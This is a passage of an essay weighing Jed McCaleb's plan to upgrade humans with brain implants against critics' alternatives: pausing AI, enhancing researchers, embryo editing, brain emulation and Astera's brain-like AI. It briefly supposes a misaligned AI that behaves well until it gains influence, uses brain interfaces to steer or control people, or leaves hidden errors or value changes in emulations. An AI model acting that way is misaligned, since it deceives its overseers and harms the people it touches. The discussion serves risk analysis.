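McCaleb thought an upgrade was about 15 years away. One commenter put the chance of that at "essentially zero", arguing that nobody knew how to raise average human intelligence significantly, let alone take people well beyond the current peak. Even a prototype that already worked in chimpanzees would probably need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and human studies, the commenter said, and no such prototype existed.

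The commenter who had left a neuroscience doctorate for AI safety once hoped for substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years, but later revised that to 50 to 75, partly because academic research makes it much easier to treat a disease than to raise someone above normal. Another commenter was more hopeful, because BCIs can make money and large investments might speed up their development. The money Merge has raised partly supports this view.

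The historical trend is discouraging. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, the number would grow only about fourfold in 15 years, and going from 10,000 connections to a million would take nearly 50. A new method could break the trend, as Merge hopes to do, but it would still be unclear what to do with a million connections.

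Neuralink has taken about ten years to get permission for a pivotal trial of a device that reads intended movements in people who badly need it. Musk launched the company in 2016, it first implanted its device in a patient in 2024, and it received permission for the trial in late 2026. McCaleb's date of 2038 leaves a little over 11 years to develop something that makes healthy people superintelligent.

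"Essentially zero" is a little too confident, since AI might do most of the remaining research very quickly, though it would probably be improving AI at the same time. Without that help, 15 years looks far too short, and McCaleb's nine-year gap is probably too small.

### Giving an AI access to the brain

Connecting brains to AI also raises a safety objection. Shulman did not think it made sense to let an advanced AGI read and write to human brains if people did not trust it. If they could trust it, they could just talk to it. A direct connection is therefore most dangerous when alignment has failed or may soon fail, which is when McCaleb wants to use it. Another commenter suggested that an AI might use such interfaces to control human bodies, since robots lagged further behind human abilities than AI did.

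Even without a hostile superintelligence, brain implants could pose a milder version of this danger. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that adaptive implants for depression already adjust stimulation to brain circuits involved in mood. A system that reads a person's emotional state and responds with stimulation could gradually influence their decisions too. If its software keeps learning, its behaviour might drift unnoticed from what doctors tested. Attackers could also break into an implant with a wireless connection.

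The essay suggests limiting commercial devices to brain areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to wider recording. The best speech implants already work this way, reading attempts to speak rather than private thoughts. But a device that raises intelligence would presumably have to reach areas involved in abstract thought, so it could not stay within that limit.

Supporters of merging reply that a part added slowly would become the person's own. Going slowly is sensible whether or not they are right. tsvibt recommends switching on only a few artificial connections at a time, so the brain can adapt and any harm shows up while it is still small.

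This is a good precaution against medical harm, but much less useful against an AI with aims of its own. Such an AI could behave well until it had enough influence. Each small change might also alter the judgement the person would use to decide whether to accept the next. Feeling that the added part is "me" would not prove that it wanted what the person had wanted before.

Connecting the brain only to itself would largely avoid this objection, because it wouldn't have to involve AI. But the result would still be a human brain running at about its usual speed, while AI kept improving.

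## What other routes have McCaleb and his critics pursued?

Several of McCaleb's critics want to delay AI first, and some would use the extra time to make researchers smart enough to solve alignment. Others hope to run copies of human brains on computers. McCaleb's institute, Astera, has since committed more than $1 billion to brain-like AI, which uses principles from how brains work.

### Delaying AI first

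The commenter who left a neuroscience doctorate for AI safety wanted about 20 years of delay because useful enhancement had come to look decades further off, while AGI, once expected in 80 to 100 years, now looked one to five years away. In the comments on *We have to Upgrade*, they proposed narrow AI systems that would detect unauthorised AGIs and help shut them down. Developers would study advanced systems only in confinement, deliberately limit what those systems could do, and stop openly sharing code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

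Another reader was shocked at how little anyone had done to win public support for a delay. Someone replied that many people in the field, themselves included, had kept quiet because they feared starting a race. They thought a loud warning might convince the world that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would control everything. Many also doubted that governments and companies could ever coordinate.

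By 2026, people inside AI companies were publicly asking for coordination. In July, 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

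Anthropic then delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model on its own, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

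The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thought the delay would make very little difference. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. About 3,000 delays of two to three days would add up to 20 years. Much of Anthropic's progress continues during the delay because the company is not stopping its other research.

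Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. This would slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but even the longest delay is a small part of what the former neuroscientist wanted.

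The main obstacle to a pause is competition. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post described a company that thinks the future has an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good future less likely. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

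Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In July the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. On McCaleb's central estimate, people could upgrade by 2038, so a delay until 2040 would be just long enough. But 2038 is probably too early, and as of early December 2026 no government had agreed to such a plan.

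### Making researchers smarter

In 2023, Zvi asked on Twitter what a new organisation trying to stop AI from killing everyone should work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "Human intelligence augmentation." He thought genetically modified children would not have time to grow up, so he looked for ways to change adults. He suggested searching the genomes of geniuses for variants that could still affect an adult brain, or trying to disable whatever makes people rationalise their mistakes. His other suggestions were to upload someone and modify the upload, or to link 64 people through implants like Neuralink's.

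In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain what the enhanced people would do. They think today's researchers are not good enough at telling a real solution to alignment from one that merely looks convincing, and compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Most sciences can survive such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone.

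People one or two steps smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves and learn to expect success only when they would succeed. They could then design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, instead of growing one through training.

This upgrade is much more modest than McCaleb's. The enhanced researchers would not have to keep pace with AI, or keep their values while their minds grew millions of times larger, which avoids one of the worst problems with his plan. It also fits Shulman's view that enhancement would help mainly by improving early decisions.

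However, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this cannot work alongside AI development. They would first shut down the leading AI companies, then give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. Their route is therefore a way to use a delay in AI development, and does nothing to bring one about. They say they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and recommend investing in other options too.

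A small group of supergeniuses in charge of building superintelligence might also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares take this worry seriously. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution. One forum critic thought that anyone afraid of machines smarter than people should be just as afraid of people with IQs over 300 and an ordinary desire for status. Another replied that humans at least start out caring about one another, and would probably keep doing so unless someone radically rearranged their brains.

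The reply is fairly convincing for small improvements to healthy people, but less so for Yudkowsky's idea of switching off rationalisation, because, as he acknowledged, the same brain circuits may also do useful things. A commenter worried that trying to make the brain more rational might accidentally remove empathy. Someone else suggested trying a much longer training programme for alignment researchers before concluding that people are not clever enough, which would at least be cheaper and safer to test.

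### Genetic enhancement

Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics is the most feasible way to raise intelligence by 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius. Reprogenetics uses reproductive technology to influence the genes of future children. Companies already screen embryos to help parents reduce their children's risk of disease. Shulman's point about early brain development is a reason to expect a larger effect from changing an embryo than from changing an adult.

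Editing an embryo also requires far fewer changes than editing an adult, in whom researchers would have to alter billions of cells. One forum commenter estimated that a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived, provided researchers knew enough of the right variants. Another commenter objected that the variants already linked to high intelligence have a fairly small combined effect, so the missing knowledge matters a great deal.

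The most serious objection is still Yudkowsky's, that the children would grow up too late. Shulman thought genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect and was worth pursuing only in case AI took a long time. A commenter replied that very intelligent people can do creative work while they are young. But a child conceived in early 2027 would be only 12 at the start of 2040, so even the AI Futures Project's proposed delay would leave that child little time to contribute.

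In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years and a substantial chance of taking many decades. Genetic enhancement would help if AGI takes many decades or is delayed for a long time. That makes the research reasonable to fund, but it would not meet McCaleb's deadline.

Benson-Tilsen has also asked whether smarter people would make a disaster from AI more or less likely. His main argument that they would make it less likely, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Making an AI that wreaks havoc is easier than making one that helps people, and researchers may get only one attempt. A world full of human geniuses curing diseases would also have less reason to gamble on AGI. Smarter AI researchers might see the danger sooner, and their obvious ability would make their warnings harder for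 colleagues to ignore.

He also argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger, because making them less intelligent would not, and their present intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best level. The first premise is doubtful, because if AGI research depends on rare talent, a less intelligent humanity would build AGI more slowly and might be safer for longer.

Benson-Tilsen makes much the same point when he lists ways that enhancement could backfire. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven methods with enormous computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Greater intelligence would especially speed up Blue research, which is limited by the difficulty of its ideas. Regulators would also struggle to detect Blue research, since people can do it on ordinary computers. Money and status would draw many of the new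 geniuses into Red research. Passing laws depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, which greater intelligence would not speed up much. He does not believe all of these arguments as he presents them, but he says that some give him real pause.

The reasons for concern look stronger if AI companies keep operating as they do now, because they already recruit many very capable researchers and could recruit the enhanced ones too. A shutdown would make Red research much less attractive, but it would do less about Blue research, which genius would help most.

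Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team, whereas Benson-Tilsen assumes anyone who wants enhancement can have it. He thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Wider access makes it harder for a small group to seize power, but also means nobody can reserve the benefits for people who will work on alignment.

His approach goes only part of the way towards the wisdom McCaleb wanted. Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom, judgement and empathy as forms of intelligence, but leaves out kindness and emotional regulation. In practice, he says, researchers can increase only what they can measure, which mainly means IQ. He argues that wisdom is a difficult mental task and that smarter people should be better at it. That may be partly true, but people with high IQs can still be cruel.

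### Emulating brains

McCaleb mentioned uploading only in passing, but Shulman thought it had more potential than implants. To emulate someone, researchers would need a detailed map of that person's brain, a good model of how its parts behave, and enough computing power to run the emulation.

An emulation's operators could copy it or run it faster than a living brain by adding hardware. Shulman thought that people could also gradually enhance emulations into enormous superintelligent minds that had started out human. That outcome is closer to what McCaleb hoped for than anything an implant is likely to achieve.

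The most worrying objection is that neuroscientists might help someone build AGI long before anyone could copy a person. A faithful emulation needs the details of one particular brain, while an AGI developer might need only the general methods by which brains learn. Shulman's example is the algorithms used by cortical columns, small repeating units in the cortex. If researchers worked these out first, a company could use them in an AI that had no human memories or attachments.

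For that reason, Shulman suggested attempting emulation with the help of early AGI. An advanced AGI could develop the technology quickly, and by then there would be less reason to worry that the work would bring about AGI. But people would have to trust the AGI to do the work correctly. An AI with aims of its own could leave errors in the emulation that nobody could find, or slightly alter the person's values. This plan therefore requires at least one aligned AI that is better at neuroscience than any human, and McCaleb's hope for help from an early AGI depended on the same condition.

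### Building AI that is more like a brain

McCaleb has put the largest sums into AI itself. He was already backing brain-like AI through Obelisk when he wrote the essay, and he has since greatly expanded that work.

In December 2025, Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for research on how the brain recognises faces and objects. Tsao's team hypothesises that the brain represents the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as people combine words into sentences. The team will first look for these units by recording from large numbers of neurons across many kinds of stimuli and behaviour. It will then try to write patterns of activity into the brain and test whether they produce the experiences the theory predicts.

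If this works, it could help with one of the hardest problems for BCIs, which is that nobody knows what an implant should write to the brain. Astera hopes for interfaces that work with the brain's deeper representations, for example to restore natural vision to blind people. Astera does not promise to make anyone more intelligent, but the experiments could provide some of the knowledge McCaleb's upgrade would require.

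Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade for the AGI side. George came from Google DeepMind. At an earlier company, Vicarious, he had built a system that learned to solve text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person would need. His team at Astera will look for designs that keep learning from experience and plan far ahead. The two programmes will work together, using discoveries about the brain as ideas for AI designs and problems in AI as ideas for experiments.

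McCaleb gives two reasons for looking beyond today's standard models. The first is that they lack human abilities such as long-range planning and learning from a handful of examples. The claim about planning already looks dated, since Claude now leads a substantial share of Anthropic's AI research. His second reason, efficiency, is better. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and people need far less data than companies use to train a large model.

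His other reason is safety. McCaleb writes that researchers cannot reliably explain why current models make the decisions they do, or keep a model's goals aligned in circumstances it was not trained for. He hopes that principles from biology could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". In 2023 he had called AI systems "so alien". He now seems to think, though he does not say so, that much of this strangeness comes from how companies build AI, so a different design could reduce it.

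A brain-like design may well not be enough, because a machine could learn and perceive as people do and still have different goals. This is especially likely if engineers copy the methods of the neocortex and leave out the parts of the brain involved in feeling and drive. The awful people McCaleb worried about in 2023 have human brains, so even copying the whole brain would not guarantee good values.

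Astera's *AI Safety* acknowledges that a brain-like approach could prove significantly riskier, and argues that learning this would also be useful. The institute funds Simplex, which is trying to explain how artificial and biological networks organise information, partly so that people can monitor and steer them. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, has treated brain-like AGI as a safety problem in its own right. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he describes the task as fostering a desirable new intelligent species and ensuring that it and humans are willing to live together.

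Shulman feared that work on brain emulation would lead to discoveries about the brain that produced AGI first, and McCaleb's programme also aims directly at that outcome. Much of it resembles what Benson-Tilsen calls Blue research, because it looks for new principles that others could later scale up. McCaleb wants to share the results because he thinks progress on AGI is better if many groups contribute to it. Astera says it considers potential harms before releasing code or publishing. But once a useful principle is public, companies that care much less about safety can use it too.

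The opposite problem is that the work may come too late. Astera's $1 billion is meant to last until about 2036, seven years after McCaleb once expected people to lose control. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut alone, according to ABC News. If companies reach superintelligence with their current methods first, a safer design will not help much unless someone can still persuade them to switch.

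McCaleb's central concern has probably not changed. Astera's *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines* warns that AI could destroy what people care about. It says that even in the most optimistic scenarios, humans "will need to change to remain relevant over the next few decades", and that Astera's brain and AI work aims to help them do so. This is close to his essay's argument, although remaining relevant is a much weaker goal than being in control.

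McCaleb's emphasis has moved from changing people to changing AI. In his 2023 essay he urged people to work on BCIs, while in his 2026 announcement he calls brain-inspired AGI underexplored and does not mention upgrading people. The ten-year commitment may mean he now expects more time, or just that he thinks the research is worth trying even if there is less. Either way, the new plan does not address premise D. If George's team built an AGI that was easy to understand and did what people asked, unwise people could still ask it to do terrible things.
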